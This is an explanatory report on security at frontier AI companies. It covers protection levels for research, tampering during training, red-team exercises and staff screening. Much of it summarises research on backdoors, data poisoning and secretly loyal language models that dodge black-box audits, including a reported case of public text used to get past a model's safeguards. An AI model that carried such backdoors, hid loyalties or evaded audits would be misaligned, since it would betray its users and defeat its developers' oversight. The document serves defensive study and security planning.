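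The study has its own five levels for protecting sensitive research, which build on those for weights. At the second, the company shares this research only with the teams that need it, and has a set procedure for people who leave. The third adds formal compartments, screening of new employees, spot checks, and software that flags unusual behaviour. At the fourth, each compartment gets its own red-team exercises. Employees must also report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and take holidays during which a stand-in might notice something odd. The fifth requires government clearance or an equivalent check for access to some insights, bans remote work on them, and provides living quarters on site.

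The specialists agreed that personnel security was a critical investment, and largely agreed on what the two lowest levels should contain. They mainly disagreed about whether the protection at the higher levels justified the disruption. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and strict compartments would prevent that. A company may therefore reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

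### Proposals for reaching SL5

Private companies may be unable to implement the strictest measures alone, and some proposals call for government help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls on the US government to lead a two-to-three-year programme to develop the tools that SL5 needs. Companies would not have to adopt all the tools immediately, but could use them to raise security quickly if a model turned out to matter for national security. Starting development only then would leave the country years behind.

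Nevo suggests that CISA and DCSA design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access that doesn't slow hiring too much. This might require exceptions to employment law, and he cites the rules for the American nuclear industry as a precedent. He also wants every route to the weights secured so that no insider can copy or alter them alone. Staff who receive threats would have a clear way to contact government agencies, and anyone who could undermine a vital system alone might eventually get special protection.

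Nevo would also have the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems in live exercises every three months. Their teams would use secret software flaws, physical entry, deception and insiders' login details, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. He argues that commercial testers can't reproduce a state's techniques. The exercises would help companies at the top security levels, which can't learn whether they would withstand a leading intelligence service by hiring a much weaker team.

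However, existing government methods may suit AI companies badly. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, which she co-leads. This group of about 40 people from across the industry wants to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. She considers US security clearances too slow for the industry. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and some of them may be irreplaceable in critical jobs. She also expects the strict compartments of a typical government programme to reduce productivity too much.

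Thiergart proposes adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones elsewhere, including new kinds of checks for anyone who wants to work on the American side. She does not say what those checks would be, and their value would depend on how accurately they identified dangerous people. If she is right about clearances, companies that want SL5 will have to rely less on certifying that individuals are trustworthy and more on technical limits that prevent any one person from doing much harm.

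### Experts' estimates of current levels

The few public estimates of the security level companies have reached are informal. Many of the experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 study believed that many organisations already had much of what the study recommended, especially at the lower levels.

On 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, while others were well behind. She noted that none of this was public and that the estimate was her own. If she was right, most companies had not yet completed the level at which insider-threat programmes and red-teaming with an employee's login first appear. Security can change considerably in a year and a half, so the estimate is weak evidence about any company at the end of 2026.

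Published plans offer another clue. Nevo found that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework planned SL2 security for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definitions, SL2 would not stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. He found no concrete security measures or benchmarks in OpenAI's commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These plans show only what the companies promised, and either may have had stronger security in practice.

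In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many developers already met the two lowest security levels for algorithmic insights or would want to, though they did not inspect any developer's systems. They said a security-conscious company could reach the third level, since defence contractors already work under similar rules.

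## What experiments show about tampering with training

An attacker could alter a model while the developer is still making it, instead of stealing it. The change can be hard to find because a model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no suspicious code for a reviewer to notice. Tampering is easier to study than theft because researchers can train small models, tamper with some of them, and count how often a detector picks out the right ones. Much of the evidence on tampering comes from such controlled experiments, while RAND had to ask experts how likely a theft was to succeed.

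### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "sabotage" to mean attacks that make a model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run. Developers measure performance throughout training, so they would probably notice a large drop. Banerjee and Aarne think states have little reason to sabotage models today, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

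A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase or a type of situation. For example, a coding model might write subtly flawed code for a government agency and sound code for everyone else. Ordinary safety evaluations can miss this because the testers don't know what the trigger is.

In the 2026 conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Banerjee and Aarne define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a foreign state or one of the company's own executives. Some loyalties would need a trigger, while others would affect any conversation in which the model detected an opportunity to advance those interests. Banerjee and Aarne consider the untriggered kind the worst long-term danger, but judge that current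 models lack the ability to scheme in this way.

In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the conference paper, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case is not evidence that anyone tampered with Grok, but it gives some idea of what undisclosed favouritism might look like.

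### Who can change what

A model passes through several stages before customers use it, and different people can alter it at each one.

| Stage | Who can make changes | What tampering might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data for pre-training | Anyone who publishes on the web; staff who select and filter the data | Poisoned text among the pages collected, or a weakened filter |
| Writing the training code | Engineers, researchers and AI agents that write code | Bugs that slow training or spoil its results |
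| Running the training | Staff who operate the computers and save copies of the model | Unrecorded data, or changes to a half-trained model |
| Fine-tuning | Staff, contractors and data suppliers; customers whose ratings the company uses | False examples or false ratings |
| Storing and releasing the weights | Staff who can replace files or approve a release | An altered model in place of the approved one |

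Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Outsiders can poison this data without access to the company. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then exploit it to get past the model's safeguards. But outsiders can't control whether their text survives the company's filters or has the effect they want. An employee who can read the filters has a better chance of getting text past them, and one who can edit the filters may be able to change them to let it through.

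Insiders matter more in fine-tuning because most of its data is private. The data sets are also smaller, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check them less carefully than text from the web. Some fine-tuning works by rewarding a model for good answers, so an attacker could corrupt the rewards instead of the examples. In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. They regard employees and misaligned models as the most capable attackers, since both can reach the data and the reward system directly.

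Researchers have paid less attention to tampering with code and the training run. Banerjee and Aarne find attacks that slow training plausible but left them out of their study, and a ByteDance intern has allegedly carried out something similar. Tampering during a run is hard to rule out because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with. A full record of every step would take an impractical amount of storage.

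Once training ends, the weights should stop changing, which makes them much easier to check. The company can compute a hash of the approved model, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights do, and regularly compare it with the hash of the model customers are using. This protects against an attacker who trains an altered model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. It doesn't help if the approved model was already compromised.

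### How few poisoned documents are needed

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, as most researchers assumed until recently. If so, large models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

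The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They trained each size on an amount of text suited to it, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained every combination three times. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

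The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant noticeably broken text, and the rise was more than 200 in all the poisoned models. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

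The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

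These were simple behaviours, and the study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that a real product goes through. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. Other evidence on survival is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data was poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four behaviours tested in that work measurably survived later safety training. The fourth, which made the model obey harmful requests, did not last as well.

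### A loyalty is harder to plant than a trigger

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a form of tampering that would be more useful to a spy than making a model produce gibberish on cue. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of new test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where it was not supposed to appear.

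Training the model to have the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple trigger that paired a fixed phrase with a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complicated behaviour would require more poisoned data, and this result suggests that it does.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without examining their weights. Auditors who knew only that a loyalty might exist never found it with any of five standard techniques. Telling them what triggered it did not help. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts, and most techniques did much worse.

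Even auditors with full knowledge of the tampering could be misled. In tests with an automated auditing tool, loyal-looking behaviour appeared in 40 per cent of conversations with the smallest tampered model, but in 70 per cent of conversations with the same model before tampering. Audits therefore need untampered models for comparison.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones and had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random samples looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When the share fell to about one in 32, one of the three top-rated samples was. These counts are very small, but one suspicious conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

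The poison in that test was still nearly 20,000 times more concentrated than in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models. If all documents were about the same length, a random sample of 100 from that data would miss the poison more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To find it, a company would have to scan all the text automatically. Attackers can also disguise poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2026 experiment in which an AI model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

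### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

The largest effort to detect backdoors after training was TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The organisers trained many models, planted backdoors in some, and invited research teams to submit software to identify them. For the final scoring, they tested the software on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

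Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but became less reliable as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger or the behaviour it produces. It takes much more computing power, and gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds.

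The teams' scores ranged from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1.0, which means the software ranked every tampered model as more suspicious than every clean one. In a round on language models with 7 billion parameters, one trigger-inversion method scored 1.0, and it did so again without adjustment on a revised set of models. Its developers also tested it on 125 language models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves, and it averaged 0.98.

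However, that round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The organisers later took the best software from four teams, all with perfect scores, and ran it on a small set of models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to the scores. An attacker might well accept a backdoor that works only some of the time if the trigger will appear repeatedly.

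False alarms were a persistent problem. Models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like deliberate backdoors. The programme also did not find a dependable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. Attempts reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure afterwards that the backdoor was gone.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis" despite a perfect score on some of them, probably because the programme did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, and its language-model rounds used fairly simple triggers. Reese and colleagues also ran detection software on models in public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, but the software misses weak backdoors, so it can't rule out such attacks.

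TrojAI's results may understate how well a developer could detect tampering in its own models. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models that someone else trained and can't inspect the training data. An AI company has its own training data and can save copies of the model during training, so its investigators would have much more evidence to examine.

### Does this make access to data and code more important?

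If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor and later tests may miss it, a company should worry more about who can change its data and code, record those changes, and have someone review them. Banerjee and Aarne draw roughly this lesson. They want several people to approve changes to training data, filters and released models, and the records kept in storage that nobody can edit without detection. The two-person control that protects weights from copying can also help protect training from tampering.

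The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, but their own illustration of a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many. The flat trend across the sizes tested is a good reason to expect something similar in larger models, but nobody has published that experiment. More useful backdoors probably also need more data, which gives reviewers more to find.

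Controls on staff do not stop poisoned documents that arrive from the public web, so a company relies on its filters to catch those. Suppose a filter removes 999 of every 1,000 poisoned documents. An outsider would have to plant about 250,000 to get the 250 needed past the filter, and the discarded documents would be plentiful evidence for anyone who looked. An employee who could add documents after the filter would still need only 250. This difference is the strongest argument for controlling access, and it holds even if poisoning a frontier model takes several times as many documents.

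The usual defences against theft would not stop that employee. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of terabytes of weights, but this employee would be adding data, and 250 documents come to perhaps a couple of megabytes. Staff who prepare data add files every day, so without a record of where each file came from, one more would not look unusual.

An insider might also tamper with the safeguards. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that screens for harmful requests. The paper recommends that no one, including executives, should have automatic access to the training pipeline. Executives pose a particular problem because they can often override security rules and give a plausible business reason.

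Experiments on poisoning matter little for some attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to tamper with training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, gives the example of someone who can swap a released model for another. The note's author suspects that frontier companies don't yet reliably prevent this. That is a guess, but hash checks and a second approver for each release are worth having whether or not poisoning turns out to be easy.

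Tamper-proof records of the data would be a bigger project. Forethought expects them to give defenders a strong advantage, because an attacker could no longer add data secretly. After an incident, they would also help investigators work out which data had caused a behaviour and who had added it. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many such controls slow down research and that companies will resist them unless they become easier to use.

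### Paying people to poison a model

Banerjee and Aarne also propose that the US government organise red-team exercises in which specialists try to compromise the integrity of frontier models. They would split the work in two, because few people are expert at both breaking into networks and manipulating training. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the company's data, computers and development systems. Separately, specialist firms would start with some access and try to sabotage a model or plant a backdoor.

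The precedent cited for the proposed AI programme is Eligible Receiver, a secret US military exercise in 1997. A National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. The AI programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

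Such an exercise would need a different criterion for success than a test of theft. In a theft test, the attackers succeed when they reach the weights or copy an agreed file. Reaching the training data proves much less, so the attackers must also show that the poison changed the model, that the change survived later training, and that the defenders failed to find it. Forethought proposes a similar rule, under which the red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use.

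The attack would also need a safe setting. A company can let a red team copy a harmless dummy file from its real servers, but poisoning a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore have the specialist firms work on isolated computers with a replica of the training pipeline. They are not confident that this would be realistic enough. A replica may lack the shortcuts, forgotten permissions and hurried approvals that an insider would exploit in the real pipeline. The intelligence teams' attacks on the company's actual systems could reveal some of these weaknesses, which is a good reason to run both exercises.

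In the early rounds, the attackers would have full access and know the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages one at a time until the defenders could reliably stop the attackers, which would show the company how much protection it needs. Forethought instead suggests keeping the defences fixed and giving the attackers more access until they succeed. Either method would give a company an estimate of how much access to its own pipeline an attacker would need, which published experiments can't provide.

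Pre-training would be the hardest stage to test. A realistic trial would have to track the effects of poisoned data from pre-training through all the later fine-tuning, and Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to do this. Using small models would make the trial affordable, but, as with the published experiments, it would be unclear whether the results apply to larger models.

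## What red-team exercises involve and what they have found

AI developers publish few results from their security red-team exercises, so the best public accounts come from infrastructure operators, government agencies and banks. These organisations have office networks, administrators and busy security staff much like those at an AI company, though they don't hold model weights.

### An exercise from start to finish

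The company first decides which adversary the team will imitate, since this determines the team's time, budget and methods. A team imitating a lone criminal might get three weeks and ordinary tools. One imitating a foreign intelligence service might need six months, custom software and permission to try to enter the building.

The team also needs a goal it can prove it reached without doing harm. A company worried about its weights can create a dummy file of meaningless numbers, give it a hidden mark, and store it on the same servers with the same permissions as the real weights. If the team extracts the marked file, a thief could probably have taken the real weights. The dummy should be as large as the real weights, because a small file might get past a limit on outgoing data that would stop several terabytes. Letting the team take the real weights would be a bad idea, since its own computers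 would then hold a copy worth stealing.

A written agreement, known as the rules of engagement, sets out what the team may do. It usually forbids the team from touching the real weights, interrupting a training run, or bribing or threatening anyone. The exercise therefore can't directly test bribery or threats, although the experts RAND consulted thought both were likely to work for capable attackers. The company can partly make up for this by giving the team an employee's login. The agreement also covers who can stop the exercise, how the team must protect what it finds, and what happens if the team runs into a real intruder.

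Only a few people at the company, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the exercise in advance. The security staff on duty are not among them, because people who expect an attack look harder for one. When those staff find something suspicious, a trusted agent can confirm that it is the red team before anyone calls the police or shuts down an important server. Confirming it too early spoils the test, since the staff then have no reason to keep investigating.

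The team begins by studying public information about the company and looking for a way in, such as a neglected web server, a trusting employee or an unlocked door. Its first foothold is often an ordinary laptop with no access to the weights. From there it looks for stored passwords and overly broad permissions that give access to more sensitive machines, and it records the time of every step. If the defenders notice, the exercise shows whether they find all the team's footholds or only one, and whether anyone on duty at night has the authority to disconnect a server.

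Afterwards, the two sides go through the team's record together and note which alarms each step did or didn't set off. Each weakness gets an owner and a deadline. Some weeks later, testers repeat the same route and try similar ones, because a hurried repair may block only the exact method the team used.

### Other kinds of security test

Companies also use narrower tests, which are usually cheaper and answer different questions.

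| Type | Where the testers start | Question it answers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | At one agreed system, often with its design documents | What flaws does this system have? | Routes through other systems or through people |
| Bug bounty | Outside, with whatever the public can reach | Can any outsider find a flaw worth a reward? | Internal systems, and how staff respond |
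| Full adversary simulation | Outside, with no access | Could this adversary reach the goal, and would anyone notice? | Flaws that are not on the team's route |
| Assumed-breach exercise | At an employee's account or computer | How far could an insider get, or an intruder who is already in? | Whether an outsider could get in at all |
| Automated red-teaming | Wherever the company lets the software start | Which attacks would work today? | Physical entry, and much of what depends on knowing people |

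The assumed-breach exercise is the most relevant to insider threats, which is why the red team uses an employee's login at RAND's third security level. It also saves time for testing what matters most to an AI company, which is how an attacker could get from an ordinary account to the model weights. A team that spends two of its three months getting in has only one month left for that test.

Older automated red-teaming tools replayed a list of known attacks, but AI models can now find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own, as Claude Mythos Preview did. A company could have such a model attack its own systems every night, while a human team might come once or twice a year. The model needs strict limits, because an AI agent with attack tools and network access could do a lot of damage if it went wrong or if someone else took control of it.

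### Four measures

The simplest measure is whether the red team reached its goal, but the result depends heavily on how hard the goal was and how long the team had.

Time to detection runs from the team's first entry until a defender recognises an intrusion. An automatic alert that nobody reads doesn't count. The result is useful only when compared with the time a thief would need. If defenders take 20 minutes to respond, an intruder could copy 150 gigabytes at one gigabit per second. That is more than a tenth of a one-terabyte model, which RAND assumes could be enough for a thief. Quick detection therefore protects weights best when the company also limits how fast data can leave. It protects algorithmic insights less, because an intruder can send out a page of notes in a second.

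The share of steps noticed is the fraction of the red team's actions that defenders detected. Since anyone can split an attack into more or fewer steps, the figure is comparable only between exercises that use the same list of steps. The share of findings fixed is the fraction of the team's reported weaknesses that the company has repaired. Trivial and disastrous flaws count equally in this figure, and a company can inflate it by calling a weakness fixed before anyone has tried to exploit it again.

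### CISA's published exercises

CISA runs simulated attacks on infrastructure operators at their request, and it has legal authority to test federal agencies without telling them first. It doesn't name the organisations it tests.

In the first exercise it made public, CISA (2023) tested a large operator whose security it considered mature. The team wrote to seven employees and got into two computers at separate sites. Over three months, the team spread across the network and reached machines next to two especially sensitive systems. According to The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught*, multi-factor authentication stopped the team at one of these systems, and it ran out of time before reaching the other.

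The operator had kept the team from its goal without detecting it. CISA then staged 13 events that should have prompted a response, such as creating a new administrator account and sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data. Ten drew no reported response, so at most 23 per cent of the events were noticed. In the other three cases, the operator isolated a computer, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a fake ransomware attack.

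CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a later three-month exercise at another US operator. The red team sent phishing emails to 13 employees and deceived only one, who ran two malicious files. A security tool blocked the files, but nobody read the alert. The team then found a hidden way into a web server, probably left by someone taking part in the operator's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. The operator's security staff had already warned managers about the outdated software on that server, and the managers had accepted the risk. After the outsider exploited the software, the staff installed a filter but set it only to monitor traffic, not to block it.

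CISA considered this security hole so dangerous that it told the operator about it during the exercise. The defenders began hunting for the red team only after this warning, and over several weeks they cut it back until it had access to only four machines. The team still reached some of the sensitive systems. Eventually the trusted agents had the defenders watch without blocking so that the exercise could continue. These interventions helped both sides, which makes the result hard to score.

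The simulated theft of a gigabyte of mock data from this operator is probably the most useful detail for an AI company. A filter apparently blocked the first attempt, but the team succeeded on the second by sending the data in 100-megabyte pieces. The operator cut the connection hours later. A limit on the size of each transfer doesn't protect model weights unless there is also a limit on the total amount transferred.

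In 2023, CISA spent five months attacking a federal agency's network without notice, imitating a foreign state. The agency's security operations centre, the team that watches for intruders, learned of the attack only when CISA announced it. One afternoon, a bug in the attackers' software sent out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools did not flag it as abnormal. At 8 gigabytes a day, someone could copy a one-terabyte model out of a poorly monitored network in 125 days, less than the five months the team went undetected. A company at one of RAND's higher security levels would keep its weights behind much tighter limits than this agency had on its office network.

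Some system administrators at the agency had noticed odd behaviour and investigated it for weeks, but the security operations centre didn't know about their investigation. The agency's defenders were used to the methods of their own internal red teams, and CISA's different methods got past nearly all their detection rules. An AI company that always uses the same testers may end up with staff who are good at catching those testers but miss attackers who use other methods.

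CISA spent the next three months helping the defenders improve. It withheld the exact file names and internet addresses it had used, so they had to learn to spot suspicious behaviour instead of searching for those details. They responded faster to known methods and detected some they had previously missed.

The most informative exercises are a pair that CISA ran simultaneously and published in August 2026. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt*, reports that the government organisation neither noticed nor stopped the attack. Its tools raised alerts, but these were buried among thousands of false positives, some with a higher priority. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that staff reviewed some of the real alerts, couldn't work out who owned the system involved, and marked them as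 false. Meanwhile, the attackers were reading the security staff's email to find out whether anyone suspected them.

The red team used nearly identical methods against the other organisation, a water utility. Three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the utility did better because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, not because it had a bigger budget.

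CISA then switched to an assumed-breach exercise, in which trusted agents gave the team a computer with the access it would have had if the defenders hadn't noticed it. The team took control of the utility's network and reached every employee's email before the defenders caught it again, as it approached the equipment that runs the water system. The word "passes" in the headline of Starks's article is generous, because the utility was good at catching people on their way in but much worse at containing someone already inside, as a disloyal employee would be.

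The sample is only five organisations, four of which volunteered, and CISA presumably publishes the exercises it finds most instructive, so the results don't show how often organisations in general would fail. But CISA also said that in most of its exercises the team gets into the directory that controls accounts across the network, and that few defenders can secure and monitor it quickly.

### Threat-led tests of banks

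Financial regulators have made this kind of exercise routine. The British scheme, CBEST, began in 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, for financial firms in the EU. In both, specialists first study who might attack the firm and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems.

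The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The red teams imitated state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deception of staff or an insider. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. This count excludes failed tactics, so it can't be used to work out a success rate.

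Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Firms had left software without security updates, kept passwords in spreadsheets, and given accounts more access than they needed. Some help desks barely checked callers' identities. Some firms had not properly separated the systems where staff develop software from those that run the business. This could be serious at an AI company, where researchers constantly move code between experiments and large training runs. An insider would exploit several of these same weaknesses.

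The firms had rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores exceeded their targets in every category. These ratings didn't cover defences, so they don't strictly conflict with the red-team results. But a firm that relied on its self-assessment would have missed much of what the red teams found.

### Fake phishing emails and staff training

Several of these attacks began with an email to an employee, and the usual remedy is to send staff fake phishing emails and train those who click. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested that remedy on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received about one fake email a month over eight active months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training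 page if they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message.

Training reduced the share of employees who clicked on phishing links by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, which may partly explain the small effect. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. A separate yearly security course made no detectable difference.

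The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. A security department could therefore report a large improvement just by sending less tempting emails. The click rate is useless as a measure of progress unless the company compares trained staff with untrained staff who received the same message.

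Even a real improvement would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. If 13 employees each have an independent 10 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75 per cent. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers this to about 68 per cent.

The hospital set its email filters to let the fake messages through, so the figures apply only to emails that reach an inbox. AI engineers may also be warier than hospital staff, though nobody has published a comparable trial of them. Clicking also does not always lead to a break-in. In one of CISA's exercises, an employee ran the malicious files but a security tool stopped the attack, and the water utility's defenders isolated computers minutes after people clicked. Security money is probably better spent on controls like these than on more training pages.

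### What ten failed attacks prove

When a red team fails, the company would like to conclude that a real attacker would fail too. A short calculation shows how far one can go in that direction. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

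p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts in a row | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The 26 per cent figure is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. Someone who initially treated every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after ten failures, estimate the chance of success on the next attempt at one in 12, or about 8 per cent. Few companies run even ten full exercises against the same defences, and a single failed attack rules out almost none of the possible success rates.

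Real exercises usually prove less than the table suggests, because the attempts are not independent. If one team makes ten attempts without knowing about a certain flaw, all ten may fail for that reason. In the extreme case they count as one attempt, and the bound goes back up to 95 per cent. Using different teams with different methods makes the attempts more independent. The company also changes between exercises as it hires people and installs software, so old failed attempts gradually stop being evidence about its current defences.

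Real attackers often have more time as well. RAND's most capable class of attacker can spend several years on one operation, whereas CISA's first published exercise ended after three months, when the red team still had a workable plan to finish. At the hospital, the share of employees who had clicked on at least one fake email rose from 10 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent by the eighth.

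A red team has some advantages over a real attacker. It doesn't risk prison if caught, and trusted agents may give it access or hold the defenders back. A criminal might give up after the first isolated computer and look for an easier target, but a company guarding something that a foreign state badly wants would be unwise to count on that.

Success is much easier to interpret. It doesn't establish the success rate either, but it shows the company where to start repairs.

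### Is red-teaming theatre?

A sceptic could take these results as evidence that red-teaming reassures directors and customers without making the company harder to steal from. The company often chooses the testers, the goal and the rules, and can keep embarrassing results private. More than a decade after CBEST began, American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* still reported weak passwords and missing updates at some of the world's most heavily regulated firms. And the operator whose managers had accepted a known risk didn't need a red team to find it, because its own staff had already found it.

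None of these exercises shows that organisations suffer fewer real break-ins after hiring a red team, which is a good reason to doubt that red-teaming improves security. But CBEST's record supports that doubt less than it seems to, because the regulators test a small number of firms each year and don't publish before-and-after results for the same firm. Firms also introduce new weaknesses as they change their systems, so finding basic flaws every year doesn't mean that nobody repaired the old ones.

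The two simultaneous exercises are harder to dismiss as mere performance, because CISA used almost the same methods on both organisations and got very different responses. Both organisations also learned things that a review of their written policies would probably have missed. The government organisation had alarms that nobody acted on, and the water utility had strong perimeter defences but weak internal ones.

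There is also some evidence of repairs. After its eight-month exercise, the federal agency removed over 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts used by software rather than people), changed the passwords on most of the rest, and rebuilt whole groups of servers. CISA reported these changes in a document it wrote with the agency, and no second attack tested them.

The sceptic's charge therefore applies to some exercises and not others, depending mostly on whether the organisation retests its repairs. The operator with the outdated server had installed a filter and could have recorded the flaw as fixed, but the filter wasn't blocking anything. The Bank of England advises firms to check that each repair works and reduces their exposure, and to involve risk managers and internal auditors in overseeing the work. For an AI company, that would mean sending a second team after the dummy file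 and telling the board whether the team reached it.

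## How staff are screened, and how accurate screening is

Employers screen for disloyal staff, whom red-teaming doesn't identify, by checking people before they join and looking for warning signs afterwards. Martin and Mercer say that many established practices in this field rest on limited evidence, and they call the field immature compared with cybersecurity. Most existing measurements concern the polygraph and software that monitors computer use.

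### From application to departure

Suppose an engineer applies for a job running the computers on which an AI company trains its models. The company first checks her identity by examining her passport and preferably meeting her in person, because a remote applicant could be using a stolen identity and an AI-generated photograph. It then confirms her previous jobs and looks for a criminal record.

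The company also asks about second jobs, shares in competitors, research funding, and obligations to foreign governments or institutions. None of these makes someone a spy. A consulting contract with a rival, for example, may only be a conflict of interest that requires the person to give up the contract. If the company later discovers a contract that the person didn't disclose, the omission may be more worrying than the contract.

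Gekker and colleagues recommend granting access in tiers, with deeper vetting for more sensitive access. Under such a system, a new employee might start with ordinary code and a test system, get access to large training runs after further checks, and get access to model weights only if her job requires it. This limits what she can steal while the company still knows little about her.

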